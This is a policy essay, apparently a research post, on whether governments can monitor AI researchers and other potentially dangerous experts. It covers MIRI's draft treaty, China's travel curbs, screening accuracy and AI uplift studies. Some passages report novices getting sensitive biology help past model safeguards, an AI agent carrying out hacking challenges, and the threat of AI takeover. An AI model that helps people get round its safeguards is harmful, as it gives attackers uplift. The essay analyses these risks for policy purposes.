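An AI company can vet its staff and monitor its customers, but it has no authority over researchers who work elsewhere. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that thinks superintelligent AI would probably cause human extinction, wants governments to keep track of them. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published in November 2025, would have the United States and China lead a worldwide halt to work on AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. Much of the draft concerns computer chips, but Articles VIII to X cover research and the people who do it.

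MIRI mainly fears a system that nobody can control. A researcher with good intentions could help build one, so the character checks that nuclear weapons crews undergo would be of little use. Inspectors would instead need to know what researchers are working on.

### The rules for researchers

Article VIII restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts research on better AI chips and on ways to train AI outside monitored sites. An international body would classify each restricted activity as "controlled", which governments must monitor, or "prohibited". Countries could not allow anyone to fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal.

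Under Article IX, each country would have an agency that keeps in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, explains where the limits are and punishes violations. The article also suggests three ways for other countries to check that the ban is working:

- American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to do restricted research or who now work in a neighbouring field.
- Officials could monitor where these people are employed.
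- The United States and China could place auditors inside high-risk organisations, such as former AI laboratories.

Officials from both countries could, for example, question an engineer who used to improve training methods at an AI company and now works for a robotics firm. They could ask about her new job, possibly with someone from her own government in the room to prevent misconduct, and would also learn when she changed jobs again. MIRI says penalties may need to be severe, and suggests that governments consider treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

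Article X protects people who report violations. It covers suppliers, contractors and family members as well as employees, which makes it much broader than California's whistleblower law. Countries would have to offer whistleblowers asylum, and MIRI also suggests paying them.

### Why MIRI thinks chip limits are not enough

MIRI's draft would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10<sup>22</sup>. These limits would become less effective if research continued, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computing. MIRI cites an estimate that the number of operations needed falls by a factor of three each year.

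At that rate, a result that takes 10<sup>24</sup> operations today would take 10<sup>24</sup>/3<sup>*t*</sup> after *t* years, falling to 10<sup>22</sup> in about 4.2 years. After that, anyone could train a model as capable as one the treaty now forbids, without permission. Governments could keep lowering the limits, but eventually they would have to monitor ordinary consumer computers. MIRI doubts that this is possible and considers it morally undesirable.

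Progress can also come in jumps. The draft cites one estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of average progress. Someone might even find an entirely different approach to AI that needs few chips.

A ban on research by humans would not cover research by AI models. MIRI assumed that the models of August 2025 could not do much to advance superintelligence by themselves. Models now do a growing share of the research at leading companies, so a halt that started today would probably also have to restrict how people use existing models. MIRI warned that such controls would be more invasive than limits on training.

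### How many people governments would have to follow

The work involved depends enormously on which researchers count. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one official can interview and keep up with 100 people.

| Group | MIRI's estimate of its size | Officials needed |
|---|---|---|
| People critical to frontier development | Probably hundreds | Fewer than 10 |
| Technical staff at top AI companies | About 5,000 | 50 |
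| Attendees of top AI conferences | About 70,000 | 700 |
| Employees of the main chip companies | About 1 million | 10,000 |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions or tens of millions | Tens or hundreds of thousands |

These estimates are rough. For the company staff, MIRI added up the contributors named in announcements and papers for six AI models, a total of 2,708, and then allowed for companies such as Anthropic that do not publish enough detail. The estimate of "hundreds" rests on common opinion and one interview, in which David Luan, who then led an Amazon AI laboratory, estimated that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge computing budget to develop a frontier model. Luan was judging whom to hire, and many other people might be able to make a dangerous discovery.

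Governments could easily afford to track the first two groups. But the people in those groups are good at the current, expensive way of building AI, and MIRI wants to restrict research partly because somebody might find a cheap alternative. That person could just as well be a graduate student who has never worked for a top company. MIRI accepts that a few researchers with ordinary hardware would be much harder to detect than a large project. Extending the list to conference attendees would catch more of them, but it would also mean questioning tens of thousands of people who are doing nothing wrong.

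For chip-making, MIRI suggests monitoring companies instead of individual employees. A handful of people cannot secretly build a chip factory, because the industry depends on many specialised suppliers.

### Paying weapons scientists to do something else

MIRI cites the International Science and Technology Center as a precedent for monitoring researchers' employment. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia founded the Center after the Soviet Union collapsed. Thousands of weapons scientists had lost most of their income, and Western governments feared that some would sell their skills to countries such as Iran or North Korea. From 1994, the Center paid these scientists to do peaceful research.

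There is some evidence that Western grants like these helped. Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber surveyed 602 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists for a 2005 article in *International Security*. About 20 per cent said they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq, but scientists who had received Western grants were significantly less likely to say so. However, the grants may have gone to scientists already friendlier to the West, and saying you would consider such work is very different from taking it.

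Paying the right people was difficult. In 2007 GAO examined a similar programme run by the US Energy Department and found that more than half of the roughly 6,450 scientists on the projects it reviewed had never claimed any experience with weapons of mass destruction. Some institutes were using the money to recruit young scientists, so the programme may have helped to replenish the weapons expertise it was meant to reduce.

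The Center is a weak precedent for compulsory tracking. It learned where weapons scientists worked and what they were doing because they wanted its grants, and a scientist who disliked the arrangement could decline the money. Under Article IX, a researcher who stopped answering questions would presumably come under suspicion. The voluntary approach is also weak, because a government can withdraw its cooperation. Russia announced in 2010 that it would leave the Center, which later moved its headquarters to Kazakhstan.

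Buying out AI researchers would cost far more than supporting impoverished physicists. *Is It Time for an AI Expert Protection Program?* (Frazier, 2025) relays Sam Altman's claim that Meta offered many OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million. Even so, governments could pay each of the 5,000 people in MIRI's second group $1 million a year. This would cost $5 billion a year, a third of the $15 billion that Frazier says Meta put into its superintelligence team. Such an offer might well satisfy people who want a comfortable life and interesting work, but it would do little to stop a researcher who believes that superintelligence will cure every disease.

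### Secret from the moment of discovery

MIRI uses the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as a precedent for the ban on research itself. Under the act's "born secret" doctrine, information about making nuclear weapons is secret by default, even if a private citizen works it out without seeing a government document. Officials decide what to release. The treaty's research body would make similar decisions about AI.

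The doctrine's constitutionality is unsettled. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so the Supreme Court never ruled. A ban on teaching and publishing AI methods would probably face the same First Amendment challenge, from many more people.

Nuclear weapons research began inside a secret government project, whereas AI researchers have published their methods for decades. Cryptography is a closer comparison. Strong encryption spread around the world even though the United States treated encryption as a weapon for export purposes until 1996 and officials have imposed hundreds of secrecy orders on related patents.

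The doctrine at least restricts information and leaves people's careers alone. It does not require physicists to tell foreign officials where they work.

### China's limits on researchers' travel

China already tracks some of its AI researchers, although its aim is to keep their knowledge in the country. Many of the details come from anonymous sources. The first reports concerned DeepSeek, whose staff began handing over their passports in March 2025, soon after its R1 model drew worldwide attention. Around the same time, officials warned leading AI entrepreneurs against visiting the United States, partly for fear that US authorities might detain them as bargaining chips. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* describes the passport rule as an informal exit ban without judicial review.

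The restrictions also applied to founders who had moved abroad. Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, two founders of the AI company Manus, lived in Singapore when officials summoned them to Beijing in March 2026. Officials questioned them about Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus and told them they could not leave China, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). In April, the government ordered Meta to undo the purchase.

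Bloomberg Law reported in *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) that by May, people doing advanced AI work at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to travel abroad. China had long imposed similar limits on academics and state-company executives. It was unclear whether officials chose people by seniority or by role (Nusca, *China restricts travel for top AI talent*, 2026).

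A published regulation followed on 31 July and took effect on 15 September. Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) translates the text. Article 4 lets ministries stop citizens from leaving if they break export control or technology trade rules in a way that "may endanger" industrial or technological security. It sets no time limit on these bans, although bans for some other offences last between six months and three years. Article 6 requires officials to give the person written reasons and explain how to challenge the decision, unless doing so could affect national security. Officials could easily use that exception against AI researchers.

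CISTEC, a Japanese export control centre, concludes in *出入国管理に関する国務院の規定* (2026) that Article 4 provides a clear legal basis for bans like the one on the Manus chief executive. The advocacy group Human Rights in China (2026) was more worried about the part of the article that covers conduct abroad, noting that embassies and provincial governments would judge what a citizen had done overseas. China's internet regulator responded to public concern by saying that the rules target people involved in illegal cross-border activity and don't affect ordinary travellers, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security or tech export* (2026).

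In late September, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now also need approval for even a short trip abroad. *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026) adds that this is not a total ban and may not apply to every restricted person's family. Officials plan to add more people over time.

The restrictions could backfire, because ambitious researchers may leave early in their careers, before they are important enough for anyone to stop them, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026). Fear of American investigators seems to have led some scientists of Chinese descent to leave the United States. Damien Ma of Carnegie China, a research centre, told a newspaper that "carrots are more important than sticks" for keeping talent.

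Democracies could also be tempted to use these methods. Frazier cites a finding that about a quarter of DeepSeek's roughly 200 researchers had spent time at American institutions. Without endorsing the idea, Frazier notes that the United States could have delayed the company by monitoring those 50 people and impeding their return to China.

### Whether tracking would strengthen authoritarian governments

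MIRI acknowledges that governments could abuse the power to track researchers, but argues that the present course carries a far greater risk of authoritarian rule. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, perhaps one to ten people would control it, and they might gain unrivalled economic and military power. A halt would give everyone else time to set up proper checks.

That reply should persuade people who expect companies to build a superintelligence they can control. MIRI thinks this is unlikely. It thinks the AI would most likely take over, with nobody ruling through it, which would be worse than a dictatorship but is a different danger. MIRI could fairly answer that even a small chance of permanent tyranny matters. But the treaty would also leave governments free to use existing AI, which is already good enough to help a police state read its citizens' messages.

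A bigger problem is that the reply compares the whole treaty with no treaty. Somebody could support the limits on chips and still object to interviewing researchers. MIRI's argument about algorithms is a better answer to that objection. If research continues, governments may end up having to monitor everyone's computer, and following several thousand specialists would be much less intrusive. The argument holds only if the list stays short and the tracking slows research down, and MIRI's own worry about small teams gives reason to doubt both.

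MIRI's draft suggests limiting abuse through multilateral control, narrow powers and transparency. How well some of its protections work would depend heavily on the country. A government observer at an interview protects a researcher in a free country, but in an authoritarian one the observer would let the state hear everything the researcher tells foreigners.

Article X has the same weakness. It forbids governments from punishing whistleblowers or their families by restricting their movement. China now restricts the movement of some AI executives and their families, for other reasons. A Chinese researcher who wanted to report a secret state project would first need to leave the country, which might require the government's permission. China would also sit on the council that runs the treaty. Unless it ended its exit bans, the offer of asylum would be of little use to the people whose evidence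 other countries would most need.

### When a list of experts becomes a target list

Attacks on nuclear scientists show another way governments could misuse a list of AI experts. The political scientists Jenna Jordan and Rachel Whitlark have counted more than 100 nuclear scientists who have been captured, threatened, injured or killed since 1944. Frazier describes several cases. A member of the American atomic bomb project urged Oppenheimer to consider having a German physicist killed. In 1980 Yahia El-Meshad, who led Iraq's nuclear programme, was found beaten to death in a Paris hotel room. Four Iranian nuclear scientists died in suspected assassinations between 2010 and 2012, and Israel killed at least nine more in June 2025.

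In 2007 the UN Security Council named two of Iran's best-known scientists, Mohsen Fakhrizadeh and Fereydoon Abbasi, in a sanctions resolution because of their work. Fakhrizadeh died in a 2020 attack that Iran blamed on Israel. Abbasi survived a bombing in 2010 but died in the Israeli strikes of June 2025. Israel had its own intelligence on both men and probably did not need the UN's help. Still, the diplomats who listed them to freeze their assets and restrict their travel could not control how anyone else used the names.

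Most AI experts work for private companies, and much of what they build is for civilian use, so attacking them would be harder to justify than attacking weapons scientists. Frazier thinks the law of war leaves their status unclear, because a civilian who takes a direct part in hostilities can lose protection. MIRI's research ban could also make the few people who know how to do the banned research more valuable to a government planning to break the ban, and more threatening to that government's rivals.

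Frazier proposes a voluntary protection programme modelled on witness protection, which costs a little more than $80,000 per person per year. Protecting 5,000 people at that price would cost about $400 million a year, although guarding people who keep their names and public roles would cost more. A cheaper option is for companies to tell the FBI about their top researchers' travel plans and any threatening messages. Either scheme would give the government another detailed file on the same people. Frazier acknowledges this danger, citing Nikolai Vavilov, a leading Soviet geneticist. The state had begun a file on him by 1929, arrested him in 1940 and let him die in prison.

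The treaty would require inspectors to keep researchers' information as confidential as possible. MIRI suggests borrowing a rule from intelligence agencies that nobody may pass on shared information without the consent of the agency that supplied it. This could keep the names from other countries and terrorists, but not from the American and Chinese officials who conduct the interviews. As MIRI notes, the rule can also keep information from oversight bodies, so the secrecy that protects researchers from attack could make it harder to discover that their own government was misusing the list.

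## Whether the dangerous few can be identified

A list of researchers, staff or users may include everyone who could cause a catastrophe, but almost none of the people on it ever will, so someone still has to pick out the few who might. Existing programmes have both cleared dangerous people and flagged harmless ones.

| Group | People flagged | Evidence of false alarms | Evidence of misses |
|---|---|---|---|
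| US nuclear weapons staff | 1,900 of 66,510 decertified in 1990 | 83% of the guards reexamined in 2016 could qualify | Two certified submarine technicians who committed murder |
| US pathogen researchers | 192 of 31,349 applications refused by 2009 | 22 of 58 appeals succeeded | Bruce Ivins, if the FBI was right |
| Suspected communists | At least 26,000 on one FBI list | J. Robert Oppenheimer | Klaus Fuchs, whom MI5 cleared |
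| ChatGPT users | More than 200 police referrals in July to September 2026 | Not published | The Tumbler Ridge attacker, whom staff noticed but did not report |

These figures measure different things, so ranking the programmes by them would be a mistake. Most nuclear decertifications, for instance, had nothing to do with sabotage. Nobody knows how many would-be mass killers were in the groups screened, so we can't tell how well any programme finds them. We can still work out how accurate a test would have to be.

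### The arithmetic of false alarms

Take a group of *N* people, *k* of whom are planning an attack. A test catches a share *s* of the plotters and wrongly flags a share *f* of everyone else. It therefore flags *sk* plotters and *f*(*N* − *k*) innocent people, and the share of flagged people who are real plotters is:

*sk* / (*sk* + *f*(*N* − *k*))

The table shows the results of this formula for a test that catches 80 per cent of plotters and flags 1 per cent of innocent people. The group of 5,000 is about the size of the technical staff at the top AI companies.

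| Group size | Plotters | Expected number caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1 | 0.8 | About 50 | 1.6% |
| 1,000,000 | 200 | 160 | About 10,000 | 1.6% |
| 5,000 | 10 | 8 | About 50 | 14% |

The first two groups have the same proportion of plotters, so the test is wrong equally often in both. Testing a smaller group produces fewer false alarms, but it lowers their proportion only if plotters are more common in that group. The number of false alarms matters in practice because it determines how many investigators are needed. If one investigator needs two weeks to clear a suspect, clearing 50 false alarms in a year would require two investigators, and clearing 10,000 would require about 400.

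One plotter in 5,000 is also a pessimistic guess, 200 times Bostrom's rate of one undeterrable person in a million. At his rate, only about one in 12,500 people flagged by the test would be a plotter. Even at one in 5,000, most flags would be wrong unless the test flagged fewer than one in 6,000 innocent people.

Watching what people do can help much more than shortening the list. Suppose a company's logs show that 20 employees tried to copy model weights without a work reason, and one of them is a thief. If the company ran the same test on those 20, about 81 per cent of its flags would be correct. This works only if the thief does something unusual that the company records.

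### The polygraph and the value of a second check

Real tests are much worse than the one in this example. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) describes polygraph screening of 10,000 employees, ten of whom are spies, an example that biosecurity advisers borrowed in 2009. Very few of the people flagged are spies at either the strict or the lenient setting.

| Setting | Spies caught | Spies missed | Loyal employees flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
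|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| Lenient | 2 | 8 | 39 | 4.9% |

The lenient setting classifies more than 99.5 per cent of employees correctly, which sounds impressive until one notices that most of the spies passed.

Even these results overstate the polygraph's accuracy in screening. In all 57 studies the Council drew on, examiners asked about specific incidents, mostly mock crimes. A screening examiner has to ask vaguer questions, such as whether someone has ever revealed classified information, and an honest employee may not know what counts. A trained spy may also learn to control the responses the machine measures.

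Doctors often use imperfect screening tests, but they normally have a better test for patients who test positive. The National Research Council found no such follow-up test for people who fail a polygraph. It advised agencies to treat a failed polygraph only as a reason to investigate, never as grounds for action against an employee.

A good second check would greatly increase the share of suspects who are spies. If investigators examined the 1,606 people who failed the strict polygraph, using a separate method that catches 80 per cent of spies and flags 1 per cent of loyal employees, they would flag about six spies and 16 loyal employees. Spies would then make up 29 per cent of the suspects, up from 0.5 per cent. But more spies would escape, nearly four of the ten, because a spy gets away by passing either check.

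This calculation holds only if the two checks' errors are independent. Nervousness may make an employee fail a polygraph and also do badly in an interview. The many tips to the FBI about Steven Hatfill were not independent either, because they largely reflected his expertise. The flask that cleared him was a better check because it was evidence about the crime rather than his character.

### Whether AI makes more people capable in biology

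Even a good system of checks may become unmanageable if AI greatly enlarges the group to be monitored. Researchers use uplift studies to test whether AI enlarges this group, comparing people with AI models to people with only the internet.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology problems as novices without it. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets of questions that had expert scores. But the written questions went to only ten novices, and the experts had just 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so the comparison may make the novices look better than they are. About 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

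Laboratory work is harder. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt tasks modelled on building a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 participants to work with AI and 76 to work without it. The researchers provided equipment and safety training, but no instructions for the experiments. Four participants with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6 per cent).

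So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells and got further through most of the procedures. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because watching someone perform a technique makes it easier to copy.

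These results are already old because the participants used models from mid-2025, and later evidence is more worrying. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable procedure for recreating a virus. The institute also reported that novices with AI could succeed at hard laboratory tasks. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* concludes from the company's own assessments that the model could give a malicious user "significant uplift".

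Models that anyone can download may be less dangerous for now. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares two such models in a trial with 20 participants and reports no material uplift for novices. A trial that small could detect only a large effect. If Reflection AI and Anthropic are both right, the most dangerous help in biology is still available only through a company's servers, where the company can decide who gets it.

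Experts may gain more from AI than novices do, though the trials above do not test this. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* points out that AI agents can run specialised design software for people who could not use it themselves, and can let experts test far more designs than before. Checks on known experts would cover only the second group.

### Hacking after AI agents

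Hacking seems to have become easier for novices within months. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 157 people, run between September 2025 and January 2026. Half of them could use AI models, mostly as chatbots. On the easiest of three complete attacks, AI raised the success rate by 18 percentage points for novices and five points for people with technical backgrounds. Most of the estimated effects were too uncertain to rule out chance, and almost everyone failed the harder attacks with or without AI.

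The researchers then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an AI agent that can run programs itself. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The person supervising it used plain prompts that drew on no real hacking knowledge, and occasionally dealt with a stalled process. Unlike a chatbot, which has to teach a novice how to attack, an agent can carry out the attack itself. The group capable of solving these challenges therefore now includes anyone who can install the software.

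A practice target has no active defenders, so the result is weaker evidence about well-defended systems. Who uses the agents also matters. In a hacking contest with 1,078 teams, the strongest teams with AI agents completed up to 4.1 times as many tasks, but weaker teams did worse with them, according to IT Brief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026). The organisers did not assign AI at random, so the teams may have differed in other ways.

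In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in real-world attacks that use AI agents. According to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the NCSC explained that attackers were combining freely available hacking tools with either cheap, capable open models or access from illicit resellers. Neither route requires an attacker to pass a company's identity check.

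The NCSC's report is weaker evidence that novices are carrying out attacks than that attacks now take less effort. None of the weaknesses the attackers exploited was new, and the agency said the tools gave them nothing a typical attacker could not already get. Criminals and state-backed groups both use the most prominent tool, Artex. A larger number of attacks could come from the same people working faster.

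### What stopped Aum Shinrikyo

Knowing how to make a weapon is only part of making one. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a research review, concludes that practical laboratory skills remain a significant barrier for non-experts. Much of this skill is tacit, meaning people learn it by doing the work and find it hard to write down. An attacker also needs materials, somewhere to work and a way to spread the result.

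The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the best-known example. It had thousands of members, a lot of money and its own scientists, including a chemist and a former graduate student in biology. In 1990 members drove around Tokyo spraying what they hoped was botulinum toxin, but nobody is known to have fallen ill. In 1993 they sprayed anthrax from a Tokyo rooftop. That attack also failed, partly because the strain was harmless enough to be used in animal vaccines.

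The cult had more success with chemical weapons. In March 1995 members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing at least 13 people and injuring thousands. They had made the sarin in a hurry because they expected a police raid, and it was impure. They released it by piercing plastic bags with the tips of umbrellas. A purer batch and a better method of release would probably have killed many more people.

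Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed imprisoned members of the cult for a 2011 study by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They concluded that the need for tacit knowledge was a serious obstacle, especially in the biological programme, and that the cult's leaders put loyalty ahead of competence. An AI model could not easily have fixed the second problem, but it might well have helped the cult to discover that it had the wrong anthrax strain and to work out why its toxin did not kill anyone.

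Forecasters also expect these other obstacles to matter. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they considered a future laboratory trial in which AI made novices five times as successful, and associated that result with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The trial is hypothetical, but their judgement suggests that the number of people who can do the laboratory work could grow much faster than the number of attacks.

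Aum also shows why a list of scientists might not be enough. The cult's leader could order people to help, and its scientists did not come from weapons laboratories. Authorities would have had a better chance of finding the cult by tracking its purchases and buildings than by screening every chemistry graduate in Japan.

### Buying time to build defences

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, thinks long-term efforts to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists will fail. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she bases her argument on the difference between the most advanced models and a fixed level of ability. Governments can keep track of the few companies building the most advanced models, because those models always need enormous amounts of computing. But a terrorist needs only a model good enough to help with a particular attack, and the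 cost of such a model falls quickly once someone has built the first one.

A short list of people to monitor would grow as models need less computing. MIRI cites a threefold yearly fall in the computing a given model needs. At that rate, a model that needs $100 million worth today would need about $400,000 worth after five years. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium, until governments have to watch anyone who owns enough soil.

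Toner calls the period before a capability spreads an "adaptation buffer" and wants governments to use it to prepare. They could help power companies improve their security, stockpile protective equipment, expand disease monitoring and invest in drugs that work against many viruses. She supports limited restrictions that lengthen the buffer. Vetting staff and verifying users could both help, even if neither works forever.

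An obvious objection is that some attacks will come before the defences are ready. Toner accepts that this could happen if AI advances very fast or if the necessary changes prove too hard. In the hacking trials, nearly everyone using the chatbots of August 2025 failed at attacks that publicly available agents could easily carry out by April 2026, about eight months later. A hospital or water company may need longer than that just to replace old software. Biology could be worse, because a pandemic can spread around the world in weeks, while the first COVID-19 vaccines took most of a year to reach the public after scientists published the virus's genome.

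Defenders can use AI too, but they face extra constraints. Martin reports that David Chismon of the NCSC expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences are not yet reliable enough. An attacker can let an agent try things that fail or cause damage, while a hospital cannot let one experiment freely on the systems that keep patients alive. The NCSC nevertheless says in *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) that defenders can still do much.

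AI policy writer Anton Leicht disputes Toner's assumption that restrictions must eventually fail. In *Locked Down*, he argues that a government controlling the most advanced AI could use it to track chips, watch smaller developers and stay ahead of them. If Leicht is right, a government could keep dangerous models from spreading for much longer than Toner expects. But it would have to monitor AI development everywhere, which is much broader than checking a few thousand people. Leicht does not welcome the prospect.

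Toner's case seems stronger to me for hacking, where capable models have already spread and many defences are familiar. For biology, restrictions may be worth greater drawbacks, because one successful attack could do irreversible damage while the defences are still being built.

### Controlling materials instead of people

Governments can also control what an attacker needs to buy. Many laboratories order synthetic DNA from specialist companies, which print a sequence that the customer sends them. A company that screens its orders works in two stages:

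1. Software compares the sequence with those of known dangerous pathogens and toxins.
2. If it finds a match, staff check who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate reason to want it.

Checking what someone has ordered, and then who they are, is a better use of a second check than most personnel screening, because the two checks are less likely to produce the same error. False alarms also do less harm. A vaccine researcher who orders part of a dangerous virus may have to answer some questions and wait a few days, but does not become known as a possible terrorist. The company also does not need to guess in advance which biologists might place such an order.

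In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the researchers supplied 17 ready-made DNA fragments and did not test whether novices could obtain materials or set up a laboratory. A real attacker would have to do both. DNA screening might make obtaining the materials much harder, because a company can refuse to ship DNA even if AI has explained how to order it.

Screening of DNA orders has serious gaps, however. Kevin Esvelt's team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported in 2024 that 36 of 38 companies had shipped them disguised fragments of the virus behind the 1918 influenza pandemic. An attacker may also split an order between companies, choose one that does not screen or buy a machine that prints DNA. AI can also design a protein that works like a known toxin but has a different sequence. Microsoft researchers showed in *Science* in 2025 that screening software missed many such designs.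 After updates, the software caught about 97 per cent of those most likely to work.

Material controls also do little to stop insiders. A scientist who already works with a dangerous virus does not have to order its DNA, so laboratories still need to vet such scientists. Aum Shinrikyo got around ordinary commercial checks by buying chemicals through its own companies, but its materials still left evidence. Months before the subway attack, Japanese police found traces of a sarin by-product in soil near the cult's compound, although they did not act in time.

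Hacking requires no comparable material, only a computer and an open model, both of which have many innocent uses. The closest equivalent is to secure the systems that hackers attack, which works whether the attacker is a novice, an expert or an insider at an AI company. Martin notes that the NCSC said standard security practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The agents are also conspicuous for now, so a company that monitors its own network has a good chance of noticing an attack without knowing anything about the attacker.

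## How monitoring concentrates power, and what limits it

Existing tests can rarely identify a future attacker, but the people who run them still learn a great deal about everyone they check. They could use that information to silence a critic or protect a friend. Opponents of monitoring fear that this leads to power concentration, in which a small group gains control that others can no longer limit or reverse. Monitoring a few experts could contribute to power concentration in at least four ways.

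### Lists that outgrow their purpose

The FBI's Security Index and COINTELPRO operations both grew far beyond their original targets. China's travel limits on AI researchers grew faster, spreading from DeepSeek's staff to other companies' staff and some executives' families in about 18 months.

The Personnel Reliability Program for nuclear weapons staff shrank. The end of the Cold War and the transfer of Air Force guards to a separate scheme explain much of the fall, but the program's design also limits its size, because it covers only jobs that involve the weapons. The FBI's listing had no such limit, because it was based on people's opinions and associations.

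Unlike a list of researchers who might make a dangerous discovery, a list of employees who can copy a model's weights would have a natural limit like the nuclear one.

### Leverage over potential whistleblowers

The people who work most closely with a dangerous technology are also the most likely to notice if their leaders misuse it. Screening gives those leaders personal information about these workers and a legitimate-sounding reason to remove them.

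Slate's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011) tells the story of Harold Hering, an Air Force major who had flown rescue missions in Vietnam. While training to launch nuclear missiles during Richard Nixon's presidency, he asked how he could know that a launch order was lawful and came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the class and said the answer was beyond his "need to know". He appealed for two years, then had to leave the service and became a truck driver. The Air Force had a serious reason to want obedience, since deterrence depends on enemies believing that crews will launch, but Hering lost his career for pointing out a real weakness in the system.

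In 2025 former FBI employees told the news site ProPublica that the bureau had asked senior staff during polygraph tests whether they had criticised its director, Kash Patel, or spoken to the media, according to Defense One's *FBI Director Kash Patel waived polygraph tests for deputy, senior staff* (2025). If they are right, the FBI tested loyalty to one official with a tool for finding spies. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers raised a related worry, although the public evidence does not show the company's reasons.

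The airline pilots' union avoids this problem because its volunteers work in confidence and create no file that the airline could use against anyone. But a dangerous pilot might keep flying for longer as a result.

### Exemptions for the people in charge

The officers who would launch nuclear missiles have to pass reliability screening, but the president, who can order a launch alone, does not. As vice-president, Dick Cheney said that a president facing a nuclear attack "doesn't have to check with anybody" before responding. There is a reasonable case for the exemption, because a psychiatrist who could veto an elected president would hold a power that no voter had granted. But it also means that the screening offers no protection against an unstable president. According to Slate, Nixon's defence secretary, James Schlesinger, was so worried about Nixon's behaviour that he reportedly told commanders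 to check any unusual order with him.

Officials told ProPublica that Patel had excused his deputy at the FBI, Dan Bongino, and two other senior staff from passing the polygraph normally required of new employees, and that all three then received access to highly classified intelligence. An employee in the bureau's security division filed a complaint. The FBI denied that any of the three had failed a polygraph and said it had followed the rules. Bongino said he had met every background check requirement for the job, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bongino slams 'nonsensical' report that Patel waived his FBI polygraph exam*.

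Skipping a polygraph may not have weakened security much, because the test is poor at detecting spies. The bigger concern is that a director could excuse allies from a test while using it to question possible critics.

Below the president, the nuclear program covers senior people better. Submarine commanders need certification just as junior missile officers do, because the rules depend on what a post allows its holder to do, regardless of rank.

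### Control over the strongest tools

Whoever decides which people can be trusted with a powerful model can also deny it to others. The US commerce secretary had that power in June 2026, when he decided which organisations could use Anthropic's Mythos 5. There is no public evidence that he chose them for political reasons, but an official with the same power could.

A government may also want a model without the limits its developer has set. In February 2026 the Pentagon was pressing four leading AI companies to allow military use for "all lawful purposes", including intelligence collection, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). Anthropic refused to drop its bans on two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, as its chief executive explained in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department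 of War* (2026). The Washington Times (2026) reported that the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, had said the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal.

The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which excluded it from defence work. The courts split over whether this was legal:

- In August, a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, found that the designation was "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*.
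- In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. The majority said the department had enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The dissenting judge thought the law did not cover a contractor that enforced its restrictions openly. Lin's ruling stayed in effect.

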